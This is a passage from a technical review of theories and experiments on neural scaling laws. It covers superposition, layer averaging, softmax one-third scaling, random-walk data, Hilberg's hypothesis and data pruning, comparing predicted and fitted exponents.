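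The two theories can also be combined, because the network has to approximate a function on each cluster. If these functions are easy to learn, the loss depends mainly on how many clusters the network has covered. If they are hard, the loss depends on how finely the network can divide up the largest clusters, and the exponent is that of the manifold theory.

On a grid with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s at the threshold falls as s^(−5/2). Brill concludes that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2), so a is 1. The exponents would then be 1 for network size and 0.5 for data, well above those of language models. However, he leaves open how his measure of network size relates to the number of parameters.

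Brill appears to make a mistake in converting cluster sizes to ranks. The paper treats a cluster's rank as proportional to the share of points in clusters at least as large, but the rank is the number of such clusters. The number of clusters of size at least s falls as s^(−3/2), so the size of the k-th largest cluster falls only as k^(−2/3). Because sizes fall this slowly, most points are in tiny clusters, and learning the largest clusters first would barely reduce the loss. The predicted exponents depend on this conversion, but the distinction between many clusters and one dominant cluster does not.

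### What would break or flatten the curve

Like the spectral theory, this one needs a long tail without a large gap. Suppose a network had learned 10,000 quanta and the next was a thousand times rarer than the last one it learned. As the training set grew, the loss would stay level until the set was about a thousand times larger. An experimenter who stopped before then could easily mistake this level for the irreducible loss.

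A break could also occur if many quanta depended on one that was hard to learn. The network would gain little from any of them until it had learned that one, and then the loss would drop visibly. Michaud and colleagues grant that quanta may depend on one another, although their model treats them as independent. Language has such structure, since words form phrases and phrases form sentences. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) classes Hutter's and Michaud's theories as based on memorisation, and combines Zipf-like frequencies with data built up in layers.

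*On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power laws for random walks on graphs, including some walks whose items were all about equally common. Hutter's basic model predicts an exponential decline in error for those walks. Part of the explanation may be that the next item in a walk was random. Hutter showed that when the labels are partly random, the learner has to estimate probabilities, and the squared error then falls as 1/D even for a finite set of equally common items. That corresponds to an exponent of 1 for data, but the measured exponents were lower.

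These theories allow a plateau below human level if the architecture cannot learn some of the quanta at any size. For example, if one quantum in ten, spread evenly along the list, could not be learned, a tenth of the reducible loss would remain at any network size. The rest would still fall as a power law with the same exponent, and a fitted curve would show only a higher floor.

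## Theories based on the network and its training

The loss can follow a power law even if nothing in the data does. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and co-workers at MIT have proposed three causes inside the transformer itself: too many features crowded into layers of limited width, errors that average out over many layers, and the slow training of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Each cause gives a fixed exponent without any measurement of how often words or skills occur, and together the predicted exponents are close to those in Hoffmann's formula.

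### Crowded features

The width of a transformer, m, is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. GPT-2-small has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens, so it has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. In m dimensions, at most m directions can all be perpendicular. In superposition, the network gives features directions that are not quite perpendicular, so each feature slightly interferes with reading the others.

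*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied superposition in a small network. Each input listed which of n features were present and how strongly. The network compressed these n values into m values and then reconstructed the original n, and the loss was the squared error of the reconstruction. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Strong weight decay shrank the vectors for rare features almost to zero, while a reversed version kept all the features by pushing every vector towards length 1.

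With weak superposition, the network stores the most common features without interference and leaves out the rest. Its loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the omitted features, as in the quantization model. If the k-th most common feature has frequency k^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). Other frequency distributions do not give a power law.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from the overlaps. If only feature j is present, the reading for feature i should be zero, but it is roughly the overlap (dot product) of their two directions. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The overlap with a second vector in a random direction behaves like one coordinate, so its square also averages 1/m. Training can arrange the directions better than chance, but only up to a point. Among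 ν vectors of length 1, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For 50,000 features, this minimum is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000, so doubling the width about halves it.

Liu's team tested 10,240 features whose frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. With strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law in width in all three cases, with an exponent near 1. Superposition also explains the smoothness, because a slightly wider layer gives every pair of features slightly more room.

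Very skewed feature frequencies are an exception. Only about m²/2 directions can have such small overlaps, so the remaining features interfere more. The measured exponents roughly followed the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), a rule the team observed but did not derive. Under this rule, the exponent stays at 1 until α exceeds 1.5, and α is close to 1 for tokens in natural text.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on real models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and took their directions from the matrix that produces the output scores. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

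The overlaps are weak evidence, because random directions would also give 1/m. They show that the tokens spread out over the available dimensions, but not that the overlaps cause the loss. The exponent of the loss is more informative, but the wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth, and the small network had no transformer layers.

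### Averaging over layers

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the list of numbers that represents a token. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, treated this list as a direction in space and measured the angle by which each layer turned it. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents.

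In deeper models, each middle layer made a smaller turn, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This is evidence against the idea that extra layers handle further levels of abstraction, because the earlier layers would then be expected to keep doing the same work. The corrections made by neighbouring layers were also only weakly related in direction. The team concluded that most layers make similar approximations of the same correction, each with its own error.

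If a network's ℓ layers make independent errors, the average of those errors typically shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that comes from these errors falls as 1/ℓ. The layers may instead take small steps along a smooth path, which would give 1/ℓ³. Both laws appeared when networks of 6 to 48 layers were trained to imitate a 128-layer network. The exponent approached 3 after long training if the 128-layer network's layers were all identical, and stayed near 1 if they were independent.

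Liu and colleagues replaced the parameter term in Hoffmann's formula for language models with separate terms for width and depth, then fitted the new formula to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth exponent is far from 3, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that it is exactly 1. They proposed adding the terms together but did not derive this from a theory of training.

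Averaging cannot remove an error that all the layers share. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for a network whose prediction is the average of its layers' predictions:

loss = C + (A − C) / ℓ

Here A is the average squared error of a single layer, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, the loss is 1 with one layer, 0.28 with ten and 0.208 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.2, however many similar layers the network has.

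Their network had to find the two examples in its input that were most similar to a query and average their labels. With softmax attention, the loss fell towards a floor approximately as 1/ℓ for every data spectrum they tested. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the loss stopped falling after one or two layers. On an easier task that required finding only the best match, linear attention gave a power law whose exponent depended on the spectrum, while one layer of softmax attention solved the task completely. So whether the data's spectrum sets the exponent can depend on the architecture.

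### Why softmax learns slowly

Softmax turns a list of scores y, called logits, into probabilities:

probability of option i = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

With two options, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the favoured option a probability of 0.88. A gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The probability never reaches 1, so a network must keep widening the gap to bring the probability closer to 1.

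Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, calculated how fast this happens. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, reached the same law by a route that is easier to picture. Suppose a network already ranks the options correctly in most cases, and let β be the typical size of its logits. It is now unsure only about examples where two options nearly tie. If ties of every degree of closeness occur, the share of examples still in doubt is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/β²:

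dβ/dτ ∝ β^(−2), so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

The training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Eight times as much training doubles the logits and halves this part of the loss. Larger logits weaken the signal that makes them grow, so progress slows even if all patterns in the data are equally common.

The law applies only while the logits are large but still far below the size that the correct probabilities require. Once the logits get close to that size, the loss approaches its limit exponentially. If the correct probabilities are fairly even, the decline looks exponential from the start.

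Kühn and colleagues included the random noise of training, which the other derivation leaves out, and found that the share of wrong answers also falls as τ^(−1/3). Gradually lowering the learning rate can steepen this towards τ^(−1/2), though the loss then falls more slowly. Their proof covers a network with one layer and requires every example to have a single certain answer. They warn that uncertain answers can hide the power law, a concern for text because several next tokens are often plausible. They see their mechanism as complementary to the theories based on data.

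Liu and colleagues tested the law on copies of the Pythia models saved during training. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the losses of models of different sizes fell on one curve, with exponents close to 1/3. The OLMo models, another openly available family, behaved similarly. However, Pythia's logits stopped growing while the loss kept falling. The team suggested that the parameters were changing direction instead of growing, a case their derivation does not cover.

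Their own estimates suggest another difficulty. If logits were independent random numbers, β would have to be at least 6.87 to match the average uncertainty of text, and the law would hold only when β is well above 4.55. If β grows as τ^(1/3), going from 4.55 to 6.87 takes only 3.4 times as much training, which is a short range for a power law. However, many tokens are much easier to predict than the average and therefore require larger logits.

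### Attention as the slow part

Attention also uses softmax, to set how much weight each earlier token gets. In September 2026, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore extended the theory to networks with several softmax functions (*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*). They trained a small network with one softmax in the middle, to select what information to use, and another at the output. The loss fell as τ^(−1/3) if either softmax had to learn sharply peaked probabilities. They also showed that the exponent is the same for a wide class of loss functions, which is why a softmax deep inside the network can make the final loss fall at the same slow rate.

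In the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the logits of some attention heads (units that each apply attention separately) kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3) late in training, but the output logits did not. The team then trained a model with 160 million parameters to copy another model's output logits directly, which removed the output softmax from training. The output logits soon stopped growing, but some attention logits kept growing, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3.

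This experiment rules out the output softmax as the only cause and revises the team's earlier account. The evidence for attention still consists mostly of matching growth rates. A stronger test would reduce the need for attention to concentrate and check whether the loss then fell faster.

### From three laws to one

Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, combines the three laws by adding them:

L = a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3) + L∞

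where a, b and c depend on the data and the design. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Doubling both width and depth therefore multiplies the parameters by eight and halves the first two terms, so together they fall as N^(−1/3). If only one of the two grew, the other's term would stay where it was. For a fixed number of parameters, the best ratio of width to depth is a/(2b), which does not change with size.

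*Neural Scaling Universality* estimates this ratio at about 64 for Hoffmann's models. Any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, which fits Kaplan's finding that shape hardly matters.

If a model reads each text once and the learning rate follows a similar schedule in every run, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, D. The last of the three terms then falls as D^(−1/3). The parameter and data terms have the same exponent, so it is most efficient to increase N and D in proportion. Increasing both eightfold takes 64 times the computation and halves the reducible loss, so the loss falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times the computation removes about 32% of the reducible loss.

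The table compares these predictions with three fits to Hoffmann's runs. The exponent for computation is αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents for parameters and data.

| What grows | Prediction | Hoffmann's own fit | Refit of his runs | Fit with separate width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Data | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Computation | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

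### How strong the match is

The agreement is good, but all three fits come from the same set of runs. The exponent for data ranges from 0.28 to 0.37 depending on the fitting method, so these runs can't confirm that it is exactly 1/3. The uncertainty of 0.01 reported in the last column would exclude 1/3. Liu's explanation is that Hoffmann's runs used different learning rates, which makes training time only roughly proportional to the amount of text.

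*Neural Scaling Universality* also fits curves with the predicted exponents to Pythia and to the Farseer runs, and the curves follow the data well. The Farseer runs are useful because another group trained them independently. But the Farseer models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so they can test only the combined N^(−1/3) law, not the separate laws for width and depth. Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to test those separate laws conclusively.

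The prediction also depends on many assumptions holding at once. Features must be in strong superposition without very skewed frequencies, and layers must make largely independent errors. At least one softmax must still be far from its target, the amount of text must keep pace with training time, and interactions between the terms must be small. An error in one assumption could change the exponent for parameters considerably but still go unnoticed, because the exponent for computation, which matters most for forecasts, would barely change. For example, if the depth term fell as 1/ℓ³, the exponents would be 0.43 for parameters and 0.19 for computation. If depth did not limit the loss at all, they would be 0.5 and 0.2.

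Theories based on data can fit the same exponents. In Maloney's model, a spectrum with a = 1/3 gives exactly 1/3 for parameters, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute. A data manifold with 12 dimensions also gives 1/3 for both parameters and data, though the manifold for GPT-2-small appears to have far more dimensions. Liu's theory has the advantage of deriving 1/3 without a constant chosen to fit the data. However, Hoffmann had published his exponents three years before the first of these papers, so the theory did not predict them in advance. If exponents differed between datasets with the same architecture and training, that would count against the theory.

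### Where these laws would end

The width law must end when the network has as many dimensions as features, because the smallest possible overlap is then zero and the loss would fall faster than 1/m. Nobody knows how many features language requires, but Liu reports no sign that the overlaps between tokens depart from the predicted trend. If a softmax reached the required sharpness, its part of the loss would also start to fall faster. Neither change would make the loss level off above the irreducible loss.

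The loss could plateau because of the way developers enlarge their models. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, which varied in width. They note that developers seem to have gone from 70 billion to 700 billion mainly by increasing depth. If width stayed fixed, the loss would level off at a/m above the floor, even though a wider model could reach a lower loss.

Reusing text could also flatten the curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that training is limited by the number of steps rather than the supply of new text, provided the text is varied enough. Muennighoff's experiments show the limits of this argument, since in his formula repeating a dataset endlessly helps no more than using 16 times as much new text. More steps help only if they still move the model towards better predictions on text it has not seen.

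According to Liu, the three terms "will not plateau at non-zero values at any finite scale". This follows from their mathematical form, which does not involve human performance. But the formula also contains the constant L∞, which would include any error that all the layers share, so the three terms do not rule out a plateau caused by the transformer itself.

In this theory, different data mostly raise or lower the curve, and changing its slope requires a different kind of network or training. Liu speculates that the loss could fall as C^(−1/5) if each layer did a different part of the work instead of repeating the same work. If the network also avoided the slow training of softmax, for instance by first choosing a small group of likely tokens, the most optimistic estimate is C^(−1/2). Halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times the computation instead of 64 times.

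## Experiments that change the data

Theories based on data and theories based on the network predict different results when researchers change the training data. If softmax and the averaging of layers set the exponents, training on different text should move the scaling curve up or down but hardly change its slope. If a power law in the data sets the exponents, data without a power law should not produce a scaling law, and texts with different statistics should produce curves with different slopes.

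### Random walks on a graph

In January 2026, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues tested the second prediction in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They generated a random graph, a set of points (nodes) with some pairs linked by edges. It had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so each node had about 13 neighbours on average. A walker started at one node and repeatedly moved to a neighbour chosen at random, each equally likely. The sequence of nodes served as the text, with each node as a token, and a two-layer transformer learned to predict the next one. Because each step was random, even a predictor given the whole graph would have a loss of about 2.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 13.

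These walks contain no power law. All nodes are about equally common, and so are all edges. The correlation between two positions in a walk fades exponentially with the distance between them. The spectrum of the graph's adjacency matrix is shaped like a semicircle, without a long tail. The nodes are discrete and do not lie on any obvious surface, so the manifold theory does not seem to apply either.

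The loss still followed a power law plus a constant. The exponent averaged 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential fits had squared errors about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data. Natural text in the same setup gave ratios of about 15 for both, so the walks follow a power law roughly as well as text does. (The paper's summary puts the ratio for data at 50 to 100 in every case, but the averages it prints range from about 6 to 390.)

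Other graphs had quite different exponents.

| Graph | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same graph, some moves likelier than others | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges, a few nodes with very many links | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |

The number of links per node does follow a power law in the fourth graph, but its exponents are unremarkable. Graph size and the number of edges had a much larger effect, although the power law also fitted less well on the largest graph.

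The results for random graphs depended on careful tuning. For each network and dataset, the team tried 14 learning rates with three random starts each and kept the best loss. They suspect that an ideal training method for each network size might remove the power law in parameters, because small networks may be able to represent a good solution that training fails to find. Larger networks reach a given loss in fewer steps, which suggests that good solutions become easier to find as networks grow. The team also notes that a power law might develop in a network's internal activity even when the data have none, in which case a version of the spectral theory could still be right.

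### What simple counting achieves

An obvious objection is that this task doesn't need a neural network. A program could count how often the walker moves from each node to each other node and turn the counts into probabilities. Barkeshli's team worked out how fast such a program would learn. To estimate the probabilities of V options from D observations, it pays an extra loss of about (V − 1)/(2D). Adding this up over a graph with n nodes and E edges gives

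extra loss ≈ (2E − n) / (2D)

For the graph with 8,192 nodes, the extra loss would be about 49,200/D, which is 0.049 nats after a million tokens and 0.0049 after ten million. Counting therefore produces a power law with exponent 1 from data that have no power law, as in Bahri's variance-limited regime.

So it isn't surprising that some power law appears, but counting does not explain the exponents. The transformers' exponent for data was 0.75, so they gained less from additional data than the counting program would. Counting also gives no exponent for parameters, because the program stores a number for every pair in its data. The network or its training must account for both exponents.

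The experiment disproves the general claim that a scaling law requires a power law in the data. It is weaker evidence about language, because natural text does contain power laws and its exponents are much lower than those of most of the walks. Scaling on text and scaling on the walks may therefore have different causes.

### From word pairs to natural text

Barkeshli's team then made the data more like language in stages. They first recorded how often each pair of consecutive tokens appeared in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and generated sequences using only those frequencies. Each sequence is also a random walk, on a graph with about 50,000 nodes and 33 million edges. For the next stages, they trained transformers with one, two or four layers on FineWeb-Edu and had them generate text. They then trained new two-layer transformers on each kind of sequence.

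| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text, same settings | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Natural text, standard settings | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Text from the four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as text from the two-layer one, perhaps because a two-layer learner cannot learn the difference between them. The estimated floor fell from 5.40 nats for word pairs to 4.04, 3.81 and then 3.18 for natural text, as expected if each stage contained more structure that a predictor could use.

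The team concludes that the exponent for parameters falls steadily as the data become more complex, while the exponent for data stays near 0.5. Whether the fall is steady depends on which run represents natural text. With the same settings as the generated texts, natural text has a parameter exponent of 0.50, no lower than that of text from the two-layer transformer. The lower value of 0.35 comes from runs with a longer context, larger batches and a different rule for adjusting starting values and learning rates to the network's width. When the settings are the same, nearly all of the decline occurs between text generated from word pairs and text from the simplest transformer.

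The last two rows also count against any theory in which the data alone determine the exponent for parameters, since the text is the same in both. The quantization model has a further problem with the exponent for data, which it predicts to be a/(1+a) if the exponent for parameters is a. This works fairly well for word pairs, with a prediction of 0.49 and a measured value of 0.55. For natural text the predictions are too low, at 0.33 with the first settings and 0.26 with the standard ones, compared with measured values of 0.41 and 0.51.

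### Hilberg's hypothesis

Researchers can also test the role of data by measuring a text's statistics and predicting the slope from them. One statistic they have used is older than neural scaling laws. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed the data from Shannon's guessing game and proposed that the total uncertainty of n consecutive characters grows roughly as √n instead of in proportion to n. The uncertainty about the next character would then fall as 1/√n, so a reader with four times as much context would be half as uncertain. With unlimited context, the earlier text would completely determine each new character, and the irreducible loss of English would be zero.

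Hilberg had little evidence for such a strong claim. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) points out that his data covered only about 100 characters, that Shannon's method is imprecise for long passages, and that estimates of entropy vary greatly from one text to another. Researchers now usually adopt a weaker version:

H(n) ≈ h · n + k · n^b

Here H(n) is the total uncertainty of n symbols, h is the irreducible loss per symbol, k is a constant and b is the Hilberg exponent, between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about the next symbol is the rate at which H(n) grows. This rate approaches h as n increases, and the gap shrinks as n^(−(1−b)). The lower b is, the faster the uncertainty falls as the context gets longer. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, measurements suggest that b is about the same in different languages and writing systems.

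Some researchers still think h could be zero. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) notes that most researchers expect a positive value, but studies mathematical sources of symbols for which Hilberg's law holds and h is zero, to see what that would involve. It also cites proofs that Hilberg's law implies a neural scaling law.

### Predicting the slope

Cagnetta and colleagues use Hilberg's law to predict that the exponent for data is γ/(2β). The exponent γ = 1 − b sets how fast the loss approaches its floor as the context grows, and β sets how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The longest usable context grows as D^(1/(2β)), where D is the amount of training text, so using a context of n tokens requires an amount of text proportional to n^(2β).

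To measure β, Cagnetta's team made a table for each distance n. Each entry is the probability of finding a given pair of tokens n places apart, minus the probability expected by chance. The table's largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern, falls as n^(−β).

The next table applies the formula to the two collections of text on which the team tested it.

| Text | γ | β | γ/(2β) | Usable context with ten times the text | Loss with ten times the text |
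|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 3.7 times longer | 35% lower |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 3.4 times longer | 28% lower |

The last column treats the floor as zero, because the team fitted its slopes to the whole loss.

The estimates of γ come from trained networks, but γ seems to be a property of the text rather than of the network's design. For short contexts on TinyStories, GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers, Mamba (a network design without attention), and a program that looks up matching passages in the text all approached the same curve of loss against context length.

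The formula also requires the network to make good use of the context within its reach. If the loss from using that context poorly falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta's team estimated δ for a GPT-2-style network on TinyStories and found it was greater than 0.185 for every context length up to 12 tokens. If a network learned slowly enough that δ was the smaller of the two, the exponent would depend on the network as well as the text.

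### How well the prediction holds

The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each context length. With a longer context, the loss takes more training text to start improving but ends up lower. All these curves should coincide when each loss is multiplied by n^γ and each amount of text is divided by n^(2β). The curves lined up this way for both collections, and the match became visibly worse when the team moved β outside its margin of error. This is stronger evidence than a matching slope, because the same two measured numbers have to align many curves. The one exception was the Llama-style network on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with a β of about 0.65 instead of 0.88, although the slope of its overall loss still agreed with the prediction. Cagnetta's team did not explain the difference.

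For the overall slope, the next table compares the predicted range with 95% confidence intervals from the trained networks.

| Text | Predicted | Measured, five smallest datasets | Measured, all datasets used in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 |

On TinyStories, the slope becomes shallower when the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta's team expects this once the usable context approaches the length of the network's context window. A positive floor would also make the slope shallower.

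The team also had to choose the ranges over which to measure β and γ. The correlations in WikiText follow one slope up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the theory uses the first slope. The team estimated γ for WikiText from just three context lengths, because longer ones had not settled.

Even with the largest datasets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. If β stayed at 0.88, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take about 3,300 times as much text. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale.

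### Selecting the most useful examples

If the slope reflects how much new information each example provides, choosing more informative examples should make the slope steeper. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) starts with a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With randomly chosen examples, its error falls as 1/D. As the classifier locates the boundary more precisely, fewer new examples are close enough to it to improve the estimate.

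A rough first classifier can rank the examples by how close they are to its boundary, so that training uses only the closest ones, which are the hardest. If training keeps a fixed share of the examples as the collection grows, the error falls exponentially at first but later returns to the 1/D law. If the share shrinks as the collection grows, the error can keep falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. In the theory, each kept example then still provides about 1 nat of information.

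This only works when the ranking is accurate. If the first classifier's boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large collection brings no further benefit. With a tilt of 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. In both cases the power law eventually returns. Selecting hard examples makes results worse when the collection is small, because the classifier needs easy examples to find the boundary at all.

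Sorscher's team then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On all three, the error fell faster than a power law when they kept a smaller fraction of the images from larger collections. The quality of the ranking mattered, as the theory predicts. On the house numbers, the error stayed above a power law when the team ranked images with a network trained for 4 epochs, but not when they used one trained for 40. The gains on ImageNet were modest. The best rankings let the team discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, and most other rankings did poorly.

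These curves count only the examples the network trains on, not all those collected. A selected part cannot contain more information than the whole collection, apart from any information about the answer that the ranking adds. If the error from training on the whole collection falls only as 1/D, the collection must grow exponentially for the error to fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Selection can therefore save a lot of training, but it does not remove the need to collect data.

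The same network design produced a different kind of curve when only the choice of training examples changed. This counts against explanations of the power law that depend on the network alone, at least for image classifiers. It fits theories in which random samples become less informative because they mostly repeat common patterns.

### Selection at larger scales

A later paper, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), casts doubt on how far this approach can go. It argues that methods that score each example separately are generally unsuitable when they keep 30% of the data or less. In Sorscher's theory, the largest gains require keeping only a small fraction of the data, so the paper concludes that these methods cannot beat the power law.

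The best filter for a language model's training data becomes less strict as the computing budget grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web text by how well it matches a set of target tasks and compares models trained on the top 3%, 10% or 30%, or on all of it. The top 3% gave the best test scores at small budgets, but less strict filters overtook it as the budget increased. This shift was much slower when model size was fixed and only the amount of training text increased. The paper suggests that larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text.

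*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found the same pattern in models that read their training text repeatedly. With enough parameters and training, models trained on unfiltered web text did better than those trained on strictly filtered text. The strictest filter kept only about 2% of the text, so its models might have done worse because they had too little to train on. But when the paper repeated the comparison with about ten times as many filtered tokens, models trained on the less filtered text still did better. For models with 80 million parameters, however, some of the fitted curves never crossed.

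These results do not directly contradict Sorscher's theory, because the language filters favour high-quality or relevant text rather than the examples that are hardest for the model. But they show that a filter can improve performance at small scale and harm it at large scale, so the scaling curve for filtered data must be shallower than the curve for unfiltered data over part of the range. None of these results shows data selection making a language model's loss fall faster than a power law.

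Removing data can also change the slope for a single subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed training tokens related to a subject they did not want a model to learn. The loss on that subject then fell with a smaller exponent as computation grew, so the filtered models lagged further behind unfiltered ones at larger scales. The researchers fitted these exponents without a floor, so the smaller exponent could instead reflect a higher floor for the filtered models, with no change in the exponent of the reducible loss.

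### Is the exponent always one third?

The exponents for data measured in these experiments differ widely. This seems at first to contradict the universal exponent of one third that Liu and colleagues derived for training time.

| Source | Exponent for data | Fit includes a floor | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's prediction | 0.33 | yes | Training steps |
| Hoffmann's runs, refitted by Barkeshli's team | 0.41 on average | yes | Text and steps together |
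| Barkeshli, natural text | 0.41–0.51 | yes | Text and steps together |
| Barkeshli, random walks in the first table | 0.68–1.36 | yes | Text and steps together |
| Kim, web text read repeatedly | 0.23–0.24 | yes | Text |
| Cagnetta, TinyStories | 0.185 | no | Text |
| Cagnetta, WikiText | 0.141 | no | Text |

Part of the variation in exponents comes from the floor. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.17 nats with ten times as much text. The exponent is 0.141 without a floor, as for WikiText, and one third with a floor of 1.45 nats. If the loss falls to 1.96 nats instead, the exponent is 0.185 without a floor and one third with a floor of 1.06 nats. Two texts can therefore have different slopes on the usual plot even if their reducible losses share the same exponent, so Cagnetta's results do not refute the one-third law. But his theory predicted both slopes from measurements of the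 text, which the one-third law cannot do.

The experiments also measure different limits. When a model reads each text once, ten times the text also means about ten times as many training steps, so the exponent combines the effects of both. Liu and colleagues explain the part due to training steps. Cagnetta and Kim made the network large enough and trained it well enough for the text to be the main limit. Both limits can apply to the same model, and the loss term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. The final exponent can be one third only if the part of the loss due to limited text falls at least that fast. Kim's noisy estimates of 0.23 to 0.24 suggest that it may not.

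The random walks are a clearer exception to a universal exponent. Barkeshli's team used a fixed batch size, so the number of training steps grew in proportion to the data, and the networks had the usual softmax functions. Yet every exponent for data was at least two thirds. Liu and colleagues expect their law to hold only while some softmax is approaching a sharply peaked distribution, and predicting a walker with 13 equally likely moves may not require such a distribution. Softmax therefore does not always produce an exponent of one third, but it may still do so in language.

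The natural-text results are less decisive. With the first settings, the exponent was 0.41, with a spread of 0.09 between model sizes, so it could be one third. With the standard settings, it was 0.51, with a spread of 0.02, which is clearly above one third. However, the team chose the best learning rate separately for each run, so training time, which Liu defines as the sum of the learning rates, may not have grown in proportion to the amount of text.

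Text generated by a small transformer could help settle the question, because its loss floor can be measured. The floor is the text's entropy, which researchers can estimate by averaging the generator's own loss over a modest sample of the text. Barkeshli's team believed this would take far too many samples, so it estimated the floors from fitted curves. With measured floors, researchers could train the same network in the same way on several generated texts and compare the exponents of the reducible loss directly.

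## Experiments that change the network

If crude designs level off early, designs cruder than the transformer should too, and researchers can check this by training different networks on the same text. The answer depends on how a network is worse, since in the formula L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α) it could have a larger constant A, a smaller exponent α or a higher floor L∞.

The table compares three hypothetical networks, each with one of these faults, to a reference network with an exponent of 0.15 and a reducible loss of 1 nat at the start. The entries show how many times as much computation as the reference network each one needs to reach the same loss.

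| Fault | At the start | After the reference has used 1,000 times as much | After a million times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant twice as large | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponent of 0.10 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Floor 0.2 nats higher | 4 | 250 | no amount is enough |

Only the higher floor makes the loss level off. In a small experiment, the higher floor looks fairly harmless because the larger constant adds far more to the loss.

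### Models that use only part of the text

An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using a table of what followed those tokens in the training text. A bigram model sees only one previous token. Results in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* show roughly where such a model must level off. When Barkeshli's team generated text from the pair frequencies of educational web pages, the fitted floor was 5.40 nats. To a predictor that sees only the previous token, the original pages are about as unpredictable as this generated text, so a bigram model of the original pages has nearly the same floor. (It would be slightly higher, because the team left out the rarest pairs.)

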